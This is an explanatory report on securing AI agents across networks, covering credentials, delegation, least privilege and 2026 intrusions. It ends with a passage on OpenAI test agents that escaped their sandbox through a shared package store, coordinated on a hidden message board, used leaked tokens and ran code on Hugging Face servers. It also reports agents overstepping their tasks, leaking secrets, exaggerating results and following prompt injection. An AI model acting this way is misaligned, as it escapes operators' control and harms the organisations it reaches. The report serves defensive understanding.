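# Security and access control for AI agents that work across networks and databases

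## What keeps an AI agent inside the systems it was given?

An AI agent is an AI model that uses tools and chooses its own steps towards a goal. It can use the tools to read files, query databases, call services run by other companies, and send messages. Access control is the branch of computer security that determines which resources a person or program may access, which operations they may perform on them, and under what conditions. It is decades older than AI agents, and although most of its terms apply to them, some of its assumptions do not.

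The *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) describes an agent system as at least one generative model plus "scaffolding", the software that equips the model with tools. The model produces text, such as a request to run a query, and the scaffolding carries out the request. Logins, stored passwords, network connections and many of the controls are normally in the scaffolding rather than the model.

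### One task, four boundaries

Suppose a wholesaler has sold a faulty pump and wants the manufacturer to fix it. An employee asks an agent to study an approved set of customer complaints and report the pattern of faults to the manufacturer. The agent reads the records, sends them to another company's hosted analysis service, asks a second agent to review the draft report, and mails the reviewed version to a contact at the manufacturer. Zhou and Zhang (2026) work through a task with almost the same structure in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, a survey of recent research.

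Each step crosses a trust boundary, a point where a request or data passes between parts of a system, or organisations, under different control:

1. At the customer database, the agent needs permission to read the complaints about this pump. It does not need the rest of the customer file.
2. At the analysis service, the agent discloses the records to another company. Someone with the right to disclose them has to have agreed to that.
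3. At the second agent, the draft reaches a new reader with its own identity and its own credentials. The first agent needs authority to share the draft, and the reviewer has no need of the database behind it.
4. At the supplier's mailbox, the report leaves the wholesaler for good. The content, the recipient and the approval all have to match what the employee allowed.

Permission for one step does not grant permission for the next. A database can correctly allow an agent to read data even though nobody has consented to the disclosure that follows. Having a tool also does not give the agent permission for every use of it. Zhou and Zhang distinguish being able to send mail, which a mail tool makes possible, from being allowed to send a particular message.

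### Principals, credentials and scope

A principal is any person, organisation, service or agent to which an administrator can attach permissions. Authentication establishes which principal is making a request, and authorization decides whether that principal may perform the requested operation. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) calls the principal the unit of accountability in a computer system. That is a good reason to give each of the two agents its own identity. If both log in as the employee, the wholesaler's records will not show which of the three read what.

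A credential is any secret or certificate that a system accepts as proof of identity or permission. Agents commonly handle several kinds, and the damage from losing one depends a good deal on the kind:

- A password is a secret string that authenticates the holder of an account.
- An API key is a string that a service issues to a program, so that the program can call the service without a person logging in each time.
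- A bearer token works for whoever holds it, with no further proof of identity.
- A signing key is the secret with which a system issues tokens. Whoever holds it can make new valid ones, so its loss can expose every account for which the system issues tokens.

Much of the traffic between agents and services relies on bearer tokens. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Jones and Hardt, 2012) describes how a program on the web obtains and uses one. The program first gets a grant from the owner of a resource and exchanges it for a token at an authorization server. It then presents the token to the server that holds the resource, which validates the token and responds. Each token has a scope, meaning the set of operations and resources it permits, and usually a time limit. If the wholesaler's agent held a token for reading complaints and tried to delete a complaint, the server should refuse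 with an "insufficient_scope" error.

The server can check a request only against what the token specifies. Zhou and Zhang describe a user who lets an agent send one particular summary to one particular person. The system records this correctly as a policy but then issues a token that permits sending mail in general. The mail service verifies that the token is genuine, but this does not restore the missing restriction, so the agent can write to anybody. In the pump example, the mail service's own checks would have to include the employee's limits on content and recipient, or another component would have to enforce them before the message left.

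Delegation means that one principal passes part of its authority to another, under stated limits. The employee delegates to the first agent, which delegates a smaller part of that authority to the reviewer. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a white paper for the OpenID Foundation, contrasts delegation with impersonation, in which services cannot tell the agent's actions from the user's. The paper describes impersonation as common today and recommends replacing it with delegation, under which the agent proves what scope it received and that it is not the user. The service then needs separate evidence that the agent is the software it claims to be and that an authenticated person gave it these permissions.

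### Walls, and ways around them

Credentials limit what a request can do once it reaches a system. An operator can also run an agent's code in a sandbox, an isolated environment meant to keep the code from reaching anything outside it. For example, if the wholesaler's agent wrote a short script to remove duplicate complaints, a sandbox would keep a mistake in that script from affecting the company's other machines.

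The two kinds of limit depend on each other. Suppose the sandbox allows a connection to the complaints database, and somebody once pasted the billing system's password into a complaint record. An agent that finds the password and can reach the billing system from there can log in without breaking out of the sandbox. This would be lateral movement, the use of access to one system to gain access to others connected to it. MITRE's *Lateral Movement*, an entry in a public catalogue of security techniques, notes that intruders may install their own remote-access tools to do this or may use legitimate credentials with tools already on the network, which may be stealthier. MITRE's version of the entry for AI environments adds that agents are valuable targets because they commonly hold more permissions than standard user accounts.

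### Two principles from 1975

Saltzer and Schroeder listed eight design principles for protecting information, and two of them come up constantly in work on agents.

Least privilege is the rule that a principal should hold only the permissions its task needs. The 1975 argument for it was mainly that programs contain errors, and a program with few privileges does less harm when it goes wrong. The rule also leaves investigators with fewer programs to examine when a privilege is misused, since they need to check only the ones that held it. The wholesaler gets both benefits if its reviewing agent can see only the draft.

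Complete mediation is the rule that the system must check every access to every object for authority, including during start-up, recovery after a failure and maintenance. It requires a dependable way to identify the source of each request. It also makes stored results of earlier checks suspect, because the system must update them if permissions change.

Remembered answers are a problem for the pump report. Suppose the employee approves the final text, the agent queues the message, and the employee then learns that the contact has left the supplier. Unless something rechecks the approval just before sending, the message goes out even though the approval no longer holds. Withdrawing the agent's access to the database at that stage would not keep the findings from being sent, because they are already in the message, and it would not recall the records that the analysis company received earlier.

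### What "moving" means

People often describe an agent as moving between systems, and this was once literally true. *Mobile Agent Security* (Jansen and Karygiannis, 1999), a NIST publication, describes programs that suspended themselves on one host computer, transferred their code and current state to another, and resumed there. According to *Mobile Agent Systems*, a NIST project page from the same research programme, such a program could keep running after the machine that launched it had left the network.

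Jansen and Karygiannis defined a software agent as a program that can exercise a person's or organisation's authority, work autonomously towards a goal, and meet and interact with other agents. That description would also fit a current AI agent, except that their agents travelled between host platforms. They sorted the threats by attacker and target: an agent attacks the platform it runs on, a platform attacks a visiting agent, one agent attacks another on the same platform, or an outside party attacks the system. They found malicious platforms especially hard to defend against, because a host can observe every instruction a visiting program executes and can alter its data. An author's digital signature lets others detect changes to the program's code, but they knew of no general remedy for changes a malicious host makes to its state while it runs. They considered a journey through several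 hosts harder to secure than a single hop, because the protections of the agent's home platform are difficult to use further along the route.

NIST withdrew the publication in 2018, explaining that Jansen and Karygiannis had addressed a much simpler environment than the one that existed by then. The usual architecture has also changed. Today the model usually stays on its provider's or operator's servers, while its requests, code and credentials travel. South therefore treats an agent as a client, the ordinary term for a program that makes requests to remote servers. So when someone says an agent "got into" a database, they normally mean that the database accepted its requests, not that a copy of the model is inside.

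Defenders can stop an agent's further requests by closing the network route or cancelling the credential. However, if the agent has uploaded a script to another company's server and started it there, the script runs on that server and may continue after the agent's session has ended.

Some of the 1999 concerns still apply. Jansen and Karygiannis described an interceptor who copies an agent's purchase order and replays it, so that the agent buys more than intended. A thief can misuse a stolen bearer token in a similar way. Delegation also raises a problem like that of the long journey, because the wholesaler can inspect what its agent sends to the analysis service but is much less able to find out where that company sends the records next.

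### Why agents strain older access control

A developer fixes an ordinary program's possible calls in its code, so a reviewer can read the code, list the databases and services it contacts, and set permissions to match. An agent builds its sequence of calls while it runs, from text that mixes the user's instructions with whatever the agent has retrieved. The complaints about the pump are data, but they reach the model through the same channel as the employee's request, and nothing in the form of the text reliably shows which sentences the agent should follow as instructions.

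Employees may also give an agent less precise instructions than older software requires. South points out that a button click or a completed form shows the user's intent clearly and can be audited, whereas an agent may have to infer from a forwarded email thread, a scanned invoice or a voice message how much authority the user meant to give it.

Least privilege, which means granting only the access a task requires, is hard to apply to AI agents. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a draft paper for a planned NIST project, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) ask the public how to establish it for an agent whose required actions "might not be fully predictable when deployed". If an organization grants too little access, the agent stops halfway through the task. If it grants enough for every path the agent might take, most of that access will go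 unused on any given day.

Zhou and Zhang add that the permissions a task needs depend on the plan. The agent could have analysed the complaints on the wholesaler's own machines and never reached the second boundary. Once it chooses the hosted service, it needs permission to disclose the records, so an administrator who trims permissions to fit that plan will keep that one. They propose applying the limit earlier, while the agent is still choosing a plan. Among the plans that would do the job well enough, the agent would look for one that needs no permissions outside its current grant. If it finds none, it can ask for a specific extension or offer a reduced result. The proposal is sensible, though it assumes that somebody can say in advance what counts as "well enough" and what permissions each plan will use.

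Complete mediation, which requires checking every access, is also harder. One action by an agent may trigger effects in a tool, a second agent and an outside service, but a check on the first call covers only that call. For example, a second agent may still be reviewing a draft after the first agent has changed its plan.

### Three ways to end up outside

An agent can cross a boundary without authority in three quite different situations, and the difference lies in who wants the crossing.

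In the first case, the agent exceeds its task without the employee asking it to or an outsider suggesting it. For example, if some complaints lack a serial number, the agent might find an administrator's password in a configuration file and use it to look the numbers up in the full customer table. NIST's notice covers this situation as the risk that uncompromised models may still threaten the confidentiality, integrity or availability of systems. One of its examples is specification gaming, in which a model meets a goal as written but in a way the goal's author did not intend. Because the operator is honest and wants the limits to hold, controls inside the operator's own systems can do much to enforce them.

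In the second case, an outsider misleads the agent. One of the customer complaints might contain an instruction for any AI system that reads it to copy the report to another address. This is prompt injection, and an agent that complies becomes what security researchers call a confused deputy, a program induced to use its legitimate authority on behalf of someone who lacks that authority. Zhou and Zhang's answer is to limit each source to its role. A complaint may supply facts for the report, and a trusted directory may identify the contact the employee had in mind, but neither has the standing to add a recipient. NIST also lists poisoned training data and models with deliberately placed backdoors. These reach the agent by a different route, but they belong with this case because the operator is again honest and someone else has interfered.

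In the third case, an attacker directs the agent against the wholesaler. The attacker writes the instructions, supplies a stolen token, and decides whether to use a sandbox at all. Approval steps and restrained planning on the operator's side offer no protection, because the operator wants the intrusion. The wholesaler is protected only by what the model's provider refuses or detects and by its own checks at its boundary. NIST excluded this case from its request, telling respondents that it was not seeking feedback on the misuse of agents for cyberattacks. That limit is reasonable for a notice about securing agents that organisations deploy themselves. A database owner cannot exclude this case, because a query with a valid credential may look the same in all three.

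## How do AI agents obtain credentials they were not meant to use?

An agent can enter a system by exploiting a software flaw or by using a credential the system accepts. In several of the intrusions reported in 2026, agents did both, exploiting a flaw to enter one machine and then using credentials stored there to enter others. An agent can also end up with the wrong credential without breaking in, because someone gave it too much access or left a password where it was working.

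### Grants that exceed the task

Sometimes the operator gives the agent the credential. Organisations often create a service account, a login that belongs to a program instead of a person, and let several programs share it. The account needs every permission that any of those programs needs. If the wholesaler in the pump example connected its agent through the account that its billing software uses, the agent could read invoices as well as complaints.

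Configuration files cause the same problem on a smaller scale. Developers commonly keep a program's settings and secrets in one file, so an agent that needs one token may read all of them. The scaffolding then sends whatever the agent read to the model, and the secrets can reach logs, replies and the model provider's servers. *'I leaked secrets'* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes a coding assistant that could not find its configuration file during a routine code review, so it read all the variables stored on the computer and leaked live passwords. Over ten sessions, the assistant had repeatedly read entire configuration files, and the leaked material included production passwords and tokens for a personnel system. The article carries a tag for NordLayer AI Scout, a commercial product, and vendors in this market benefit from alarming cases. The assistant's own account of the leak is also poor evidence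 of why it did this, since a model can produce a plausible explanation whether or not it is true.

Agents may also search for credentials on their own. In Computertrends' *Útoky na AI systémy rostou nejrychleji, útočníci nasazují autonomní agenty*, Eric Brandwine, a vice president at Amazon Web Services, says that when agents working for defenders are given an impossible task, they start to try absurd things, such as searching for more keys.

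The most serious allegation of this kind appears in TechRadar's *'It’s 100 percent a national security threat'*, which reports that an Accenture contractor at the US Defense Department used a personal account to connect Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to the department's internal network for unclassified work. The contractor allegedly gave the agent login details so that it could write and deploy code. The agent then allegedly sent those details and a map of the network to an outside website, and the connection lasted two months. If this is accurate, two controls failed: a valid login let an unapproved agent pass checks meant for a person, and nothing stopped a machine on a restricted network from sending data to a high-risk site.

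The story rests on an unnamed source who spoke to Wired. Accenture told Wired that the allegations were "thoroughly and independently investigated and found to be without merit". The Defense Department declined to comment on the status of its networks. TechRadar describes the leak of the login details as confirmed but does not say who confirmed it, so the case remains an allegation.

### Secrets left in public

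People publish secrets by accident. For example, a developer might paste a key into a program for testing, forget to remove it, and upload the program to a public site. Secrets also end up in datasets, shared notebooks and paste sites (where people share snippets of text) in the same way. Deleting the text later does not help much if someone has already copied it or if the site keeps earlier versions. Only revoking (cancelling) the credential makes the copies useless.

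The best-known count of leaked credentials comes from GitGuardian, a company that scans public contributions to the code-sharing site GitHub for strings that look like credentials. Its *State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* reports about 29 million new secrets in public code during 2025. That figure includes test values and credentials that their owners have already cancelled. For some types of credential, GitGuardian can check with the issuing service whether the secret still works. When it rechecked secrets it had found to be valid in 2022, well over half still worked years later. GitGuardian sells software for finding and replacing leaked secrets, so it has an interest in a large figure. The rechecks are more informative than the total because they show how seldom owners revoke a credential after exposing it.

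Researchers can measure how quickly somebody uses an exposed secret by planting decoy credentials, which look real but raise an alarm when anyone tries them. *Somebody Is Hunting For Your AI API Keys*, by the pseudonymous security researcher hrbrmstr (2026), describes one such experiment. Over six days, six rented machines took 53 decoy cloud credentials from the researcher's sensors. Within ten seconds of each theft, they tried to use the credential on Amazon's service for running AI models. An ordinary script could work that fast, so this does not show that an AI agent was responsible. Either way, ten seconds is too short for any person to notice the leak and cancel the key.

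AWS runs a much larger, worldwide network of decoys called MadPot. Infobae's *AWS advierte que ataques contra sistemas de IA crecieron 800%* (2026) reports twelve months of its data. The median time between switching on a new sensor and the first attempt to exploit AI software on it fell from 19.5 hours in 2024 to 107 minutes in 2026, and the fastest contact came after 87 seconds. Attempts to exploit known flaws in widely used AI software rose from about 680,000 in the first quarter of 2026 to 6.2 million in the third. AWS says these systems attract attackers because they can have cloud credentials, connections to sensitive data and computing power. The figures cover only attempts against decoys, so they measure attackers' interest rather than the number of real systems breached.

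HotHardware's *AWS Cloud Breach Achieved Admin Access In Record Time* describes an intrusion documented by Sysdig, a cloud security company. The intruder found working AWS keys in a storage folder that the victim had left open to the public, which also held reference documents for the victim's AI models. The keys belonged to a user with limited permissions, yet the intruder had administrator access in under ten minutes. AWS replied that its services had worked as designed and that the customer had misconfigured its storage. Sysdig inferred from oddities, such as attempts to enter accounts that did not exist, that the intruder had used language models. These oddities are reasonable evidence of AI assistance, but they do not establish how much of the work a person directed.

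Agents run by honest operators can also find exposed secrets. In an October 2026 advisory, India's national incident-response team listed exposed credentials and public repositories among the weaknesses that had let AI developers' research agents reach real organisations (discussed in Eurasia Review's *The AI Agent That Reads Your Data May Belong To Someone Else*).

### Credentials that a machine holds for its own use

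A server that queries a database needs a credential to log in, so it stores a password or token or obtains one automatically from the cloud provider. Any code that runs on the server can usually access that credential. An agent that gains control of the server therefore also gains the server's permissions, without guessing or cracking a password.

One of AWS's decoys recorded an agent doing this almost from start to finish. The decoy imitated a server for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools, and offered tools for obtaining cloud credentials and running commands. According to Computertrends, the agent requested the list of tools and correctly used the credential tool 348 milliseconds after reading the descriptions. It tested the decoy credentials within ten seconds and soon opened a second connection. Over 12.7 minutes, it carried out 94 actions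 without a syntax error, including listing the account's storage and users, arranging to keep its access, and requesting a key to Amazon's AI service. It tried five methods of removing the synthetic data, changing its approach after each failure.

AWS concluded with moderate confidence that the agent was autonomous. It argued that a person would have needed hours to understand the unfamiliar tools and would probably have mistyped something. A fixed script could have matched the speed, it argued, but could not have operated tools it was not written to use. The timing fits this explanation. About a quarter of the actions came less than half a second after the previous one, and the longest pauses, of 30 to 68 seconds, came when the agent changed strategy. The argument supports the conclusion that software chose the steps, but it does not establish who set the goal or whether the agent would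 have done as well on a real server with ordinary protections.

Build systems, which automatically test and publish a company's software, are especially valuable to attackers because they hold credentials for many other systems. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Coding Tools Now a Prime Target for Threat Actors, Google Warns* describes a criminal group, which Google calls UNC6780, that steals tokens from the memory of build machines. The group uses the tokens to publish altered versions of legitimate packages, which pass automated trust checks because the tokens are genuine. It also sells credentials for AI tools to other criminals.

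In March 2026 the same group tampered with LiteLLM, an AI gateway, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026). A gateway is software that passes a company's requests to several AI providers, and it holds a key for each of them. The Hacker News' *Kubernetes Security* page reports that two malicious releases stayed on the public package index for about 40 minutes. They carried code that could collect cloud keys, database passwords and other secrets from any machine that installed them. CloudSEK, a threat intelligence firm, later obtained a dataset built from roughly 434,000 files that the attackers had captured. More than 2,100 organisations may have been exposed, though a captured file does not show that anyone used the credentials in it. The thefts required no AI agent, but they supply credentials that agents can later try.

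Restrictions on a credential can limit the harm even after a machine is compromised. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, investigated a case in which attackers obtained an account-wide API token associated with a compromised build system. The Columbus Post reports that the token worked from any internet address and had no rate limit. Investigators saw about 400 requests to copy out databases within one hour, though Cloudflare did not confirm that any retrieved data. A token restricted to the build system's address would have failed from anywhere else, and a rate limit would have slowed the attackers.

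AI tools can also find credentials on older web servers. Researchers at Arctic Wolf, a security company, saw attackers use an AI-driven testing tool to search the application files of compromised web servers for database passwords, then try to log in to the production databases behind them. TechRadar's *AntiFox AI agents hijacked by hackers* reports that the researchers could not determine how the attackers first entered the servers. In its response, Amazon advised keeping long-term access keys out of application configurations.

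### New tokens made with stolen authority

A thief who has a system's signing key does not need to steal tokens. Services that trust the key verify a token by checking its signature, so they will accept a token that the thief writes and signs, naming any user and any permitted operation. The legitimate issuer never made this token, so searching its records for suspicious tokens will not find the forgery. The owner has to replace the key and make every service stop trusting the old one, which also invalidates the legitimate tokens signed with it.

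Forging tokens with a stolen signing key predates the current generation of agents. In 2023 Microsoft reported that a China-based group it calls Storm-0558 had acquired a Microsoft signing key and forged tokens to read email at about 25 organisations, including government agencies. An agent that found such a key could do the same, and leaving a signing key within an agent's reach is much more dangerous than leaving a single user's token there.

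A thief can get a similar but less powerful result by using an account they already control to request a new credential from a service. The intruder in Sysdig's case used the limited keys from the open folder to reach a program with wider rights, then used that program to create new administrator keys. Suspected North Korean attackers hid their movement through networks by generating GitHub access tokens named after Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant that a reviewer would expect to see there. Google's November 2026 threat report, quoted in Hindustan Times' *Threat actors using AI to mount cyberattacks, often without human help*, describes this practice.

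A token that the service issued, unlike a forged one, normally appears in the service's records, so an administrator can find and revoke it. However, revoking a leaked key does not necessarily revoke the credentials that an intruder created with it, and those may give the intruder better access than the leaked key did.

### Keys that pass from one agent to another

Systems with several agents usually give them a way to share results, such as a common file, a message board or a database. An agent that finds a credential can share it with the others in the same way. The agent that uses the credential may never have had contact with the system it came from, and a service that receives a bearer token has no way to determine how many times it has been passed on. In the intrusion at Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI's test agents used a chain of credentials in which each step depended on earlier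 ones.

Criminals have set up AI agents to share stolen credentials. In a campaign that Amazon uncovered in the autumn of 2026, agents extracted API keys from AI applications, checked that they worked, and added them to a shared pool, according to Cybernews' *AI agents stole API keys to bankroll a month of autonomous cybercrime*. Other agents used these keys to pay for their own model requests. Infosecurity Magazine reports that Google found a similar store on an exposed server, where a system called Recon sorted, checked and managed more than 23,800 stolen secrets.

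An agent can also give a key to an outsider who asks for it. Biometric Update's *Google warns AI agents are automating credential theft at unprecedented scale* describes an attack on METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models. The attacker found an agent's control page exposed to the internet, prompted the agent to reveal the API key it used to pay for its model, and used the key for about three weeks. METR estimated that the attacker used about $600,000 worth of credits. There were at least two failures, since outsiders could reach the page and the agent could read its own key. A credential broker, which uses a key on the agent's behalf without showing it, would have prevented the agent from revealing the key, although the attacker could still have used the agent at METR's expense.

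### Campaigns directed by attackers

Attackers can use AI agents to collect credentials. Anthropic's own report, *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (November 2025), describes a group that used Claude Code against roughly thirty organisations and succeeded in a small number of cases. Anthropic labelled the group GTG-1002 and attributed it with high confidence to the Chinese state. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work, including extracting credentials from compromised systems and testing them against others, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps. Claude also overstated its results and sometimes claimed to have obtained credentials that did not work.

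The tendency to exaggerate matters for Amazon's report a year later, because much of its evidence consists of agents' own notes. CJ Moses, writing for Amazon, says that from 3 October to 5 November 2026 MadPot captured requests from agents running on ARTEX, an open-source system for testing computer security. Amazon had made some decoys look like popular services for reaching language models, and the attackers' agents sent their requests to them. Because a model does not remember earlier requests, an agent's software has to resend the relevant history each time, so the captured requests contained the agents' operating memory, including instructions and reported findings.

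In the largest campaign in those records, agents searched the open internet for AI gateways and similar applications, stole the keys inside, and used them to fund the search for more. Gateways are good targets because one break-in can yield keys to several providers. Cybernews reports that operators told the agents to work through a fixed sequence of countries, put companies' production sites ahead of personal projects, and grade each credential by whether it worked and what it could reach. The operators also excluded government domains and targets in mainland China. The security failures were often basic, and the Columbus Post mentions default administrator passwords and unfinished installations among them.

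The captured notes list hundreds of targets, but Amazon could not independently verify every outcome in them and stressed that the attackers had not necessarily breached every target. Amazon attributed the campaigns with moderate confidence to several groups linked to China, partly because of the prompts' language and the time-zone settings, both of which an attacker could fake. The FBI issued an alert about ARTEX in November, but the alert adds little independent confirmation because, according to Cybernews, it summarised 11 earlier reports and described no new incidents.

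The September 2026 edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker*, which covers the second quarter of the year, describes an attacker who had already broken into an organisation's cloud systems. The attacker used a coding chatbot, a prompt and a set of prepared instructions to assemble a group of agents there, and planned, built and ran a mass theft of credentials in under six hours. The agents scanned for weaknesses, collected credentials and fixed technical problems without an operator. Biometric Update reports that they took thousands of credentials belonging to third parties. Because the requests came from the victim's own internet addresses, they looked legitimate to the systems that received them. A service can therefore consider the source address when deciding whether to grant access, but should not rely on it alone.

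"Autonomous" can describe some stages of an attack or all of it. In September, Google said it had seen no fully autonomous attack pipeline used against real targets, according to SiliconANGLE. By 16 November, when Google Threat Intelligence Group published its *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) for the following quarter, it had found a system that discovered and exploited flaws without human involvement. Coin Insider's *Google Warns of Increasingly Autonomous AI-Powered Cyberattacks* points out that Google still distinguished automating those stages from automating a whole intrusion. People continued to choose the aims and often the targets.

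Much of the interest in AI keys is financial. Google's November report also covers criminals who break into cloud accounts to run AI models at the owner's expense. NTN24's *Google lanza preocupante advertencia sobre la IA en manos de ciberdelincuentes* reports that the fraudulent charges exceeded $100,000 in a single day in some of these cases, and reached $1 million in the worst case before the victim regained control. A spending limit on each key would cap such losses even when nobody notices the theft.

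In the PaperCut campaign, unlike these cases, the attackers got in through software flaws rather than stolen keys. In September 2026 the security firm GreyNoise reported that attackers had used AI to orchestrate the exploitation of PaperCut, a program for managing printers. It identified at least 440 compromised installations at 395 organisations in 48 countries, according to Eurasia Review. At one American high school, an attacker obtained domain-administrator rights, which give control over a whole network's accounts and computers, seven minutes after getting in. The campaign did not get that far at most of the identified victims, and a web application firewall blocked an attempted intrusion elsewhere. GreyNoise's total is a minimum because it covers only the installations the firm could identify, and it does not show how much information the attackers took from each organisation.

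### What simulated network attacks measure

Reports of real intrusions cover only attackers who were careless or unlucky enough to be detected, so they are a poor basis for measuring what agents can do. Researchers can run a controlled test on a cyber range, a set of virtual machines arranged like an organisation's network. They put an agent at a fixed starting point and count how many steps of a known attack it completes. These steps typically include finding a credential on one machine and using it to reach the next, so a range partly tests lateral movement.

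The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tests advanced models with a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, from first reconnaissance to control of the network. It estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to finish. In April 2026 it reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had completed all the steps in 3 of 10 runs, and in May it reported 6 of 10. With only 10 runs in each test, chance alone would produce a gap at least this wide about a quarter of the time if the true success rate were near one half in both. The results are firmer evidence that agents can now sometimes complete the entire attack without help, since one success is enough to establish that.

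Most differences between a range and a defended network favour the attacker. The designers of a range build in a route to the end, so they know one exists. The institute noted that its range had no active defenders and no penalty for actions that would set off alarms. On a real network, security staff might revoke a stolen credential partway through the attack or disconnect the machine the agent was working on. NTN24 reports Google's view that current attack tools favour speed over stealth and leave recognisable traces, which have no consequences on an undefended range.

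A campaign from early 2026 gives some idea of how AI-assisted attacks fare against real defences. A Russian-speaking, financially motivated attacker used several commercial AI services to compromise more than 600 FortiGate firewalls in over 55 countries, according to Moses, and extracted their configurations. AWS learned of the methods because the attacker had left attack plans and victims' files on a publicly accessible server. It saw no exploitation of flaws in the firewalls. Inside networks, the attacker "largely failed" at anything beyond the most straightforward paths, according to the Amazon report quoted by Carrier Management (2026). These failures do not show the limit of what agents can do, because the attacker was a person of limited skill with AI assistance, not the strongest available model working alone.

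The range is a limited measure of risk because each test gives the agent one network and records whether it succeeds. Moses says in CRN's *AI Let 'Unsophisticated' Hacker Breach 600 Fortinet Firewalls, AWS Says* that the FortiGate attacker, when faced with hardened systems, "simply moved on to softer targets". An agent that fails against most networks can still do widespread harm if each attempt takes few resources and its operator does not care which organisation it enters.

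## How did OpenAI's test agents get into Hugging Face?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for the public. Nobody at OpenAI had told them to. They had been assigned ExploitGym, a set of 898 exercises that measures how well a model can find and exploit software flaws. OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block such work because it wanted to measure the models' full ability.

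Hugging Face published *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July, before it knew whose agents had attacked it. Its *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), published on 27 July, reconstructs the attack from logs. OpenAI's technical report, published in August, includes a timed list of events and is the fullest source on the credentials involved. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examines how the agents worked together. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. All times below are in UTC.

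### Notes in the package store

OpenAI ran each agent in its own container, an isolated environment with ordinary tools such as a command line. Agents often need to install software packages, but direct access to public package sites would have given them a route to the internet. OpenAI therefore hosted a copy of Artifactory, JFrog's package store, to fetch packages for them. Some agents could also read web pages through a separate controlled service.

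The store was a shared service that many containers could reach, and it could reach the outside. Many of the containers also logged in with the same credential, so agents in other runs could access anything one agent wrote there.

Agents first wrote a file to the store on 20 April. On 8 May, during a training run, an agent had a spreadsheet task that depended on web files it could not open. It tried request forgery, which exploits a flaw to make a server contact an address on the user's behalf. The attempt failed but left a file behind. On 12 May, an agent that lacked a protein database file deliberately left a note: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" From 13 May, other agents found such notes and added their own, using the store as a message board. OpenAI says this required only the credential it had given the agents, not a software flaw.

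Also on 13 May, an agent with web access searched Hugging Face for the same protein file, using a user's token that was already publicly exposed. By 26 May, agents had made request forgery work and reached the internet through the store, partly by using information from the board. That same day, agents using the web service found six more exposed Hugging Face tokens. They used them to create a repository and then set up a relay for web requests on Hugging Face's site. OpenAI has no evidence that this activity was connected to the July intrusion, but the activity does show that an agent could already use a leaked user token to get from OpenAI's systems into Hugging Face's.

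Around 26 May, a team inside OpenAI saw an agent using the message board and saw agents reaching the internet without permission. OpenAI does not describe any action that followed.

### Administrator access and the alert of 27 June

On 26 June, agents in an ExploitGym run found a flaw in how the store checked tokens before renewing them. They used it to turn the shared credential into an administrator's token, and within half an hour they had created two administrator accounts. By 29 June they could run their own code inside the store.

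On 27 June, a monitoring tool flagged a port sweep, the systematic probing of machines for open connections. Responders traced the activity to ExploitGym and recognised that the agents were using the store to exchange messages and to get into the network, but the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. OpenAI does not explain this advice. One plausible reason is that a test of hacking skill is supposed to produce traffic that looks like hacking.

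Late on 4 July, the volume of agent activity made the store unavailable. While recovering it the next day, responders found an unauthorised account and plugins that could run commands. OpenAI took the store offline, kept a copy of its contents and revoked the agents' credentials. It then brought a rebuilt store online, removed the shared credential from new runs, blocked the vulnerable functions and restricted the kinds of request agents could send. It reported the flaw to JFrog on 6 July and resumed cyber tests on 7 July.

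OpenAI says that the leaders responsible for incident response were not aware of the message board or its significance at that time, although the on-call responders had identified such a board eight days earlier. The repairs were suited to a compromised server. They removed the shared password, but agents in separate runs still shared a server. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents could write to the next message board with only the permissions needed to install packages.

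### Out to the internet

The rebuilt store contained the agents for less than two days. Three early attempts to reach outside addresses failed on 6 July, but shortly after midnight on 8 July, an agent loaded a public bug-tracking page.

The agents had again gone through the store, using a different flaw that neither OpenAI nor JFrog knew about. On 9 July, an agent that had taken full control of the virtual machine around its container tried to connect directly to the internet, but OpenAI's outbound controls blocked it. It then got out through the store, which needed outside access to work. The store was a confused deputy because the agents used its access instead of their own.

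JFrog has since fixed the flaws. The Hacker News' *OpenAI Agent Used Exposed Credentials Across Four Services During Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports JFrog's warning that several of them could be combined into a critical attack if anonymous access, which admits users without a login, is on. The setting is off by default, and JFrog advises against it in production. According to OpenAI's chronology, on 9 July the rebuilt store issued anonymous tokens valid for a year, so some anonymous access was evidently possible. The escape therefore seems to have depended on the store's configuration as well as on unknown flaws.

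Once outside, the agents gained two bases. The first was a customer's container at the cloud company Modal, which ran an application for CyberGym, another benchmark of hacking skill. Early on 9 July an API key for the application and a method of attacking it circulated on the board, and by evening two agents had full control of the container. OpenAI says the application required no login anyway. The second was a user's account at a storage platform that OpenAI calls Organization 1. An agent found the login in a public archive of pasted text, and from 9 to 13 July the agents stored stolen credentials and attack files there.

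On the morning of 10 July, an agent found 14 Hugging Face user tokens in a public dataset. It confirmed that the accounts could write to the site and posted the tokens on the message board, where any other agent could copy them.

### Inside Hugging Face

Hugging Face's servers, called workers, automatically open and process datasets that users upload. At 04:38 on 11 July, a dataset that an agent had built exploited a file-disclosure flaw, causing a worker to return its private settings, including production credentials. At 16:07, the agents ran their first command on a worker by exploiting a template-injection flaw, in which a system executes text that it should treat only as data.

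The agents eventually ran code on 41 production workers. They controlled the workers by leaving instructions in a public dataset on Hugging Face's site, where the workers also returned their results.

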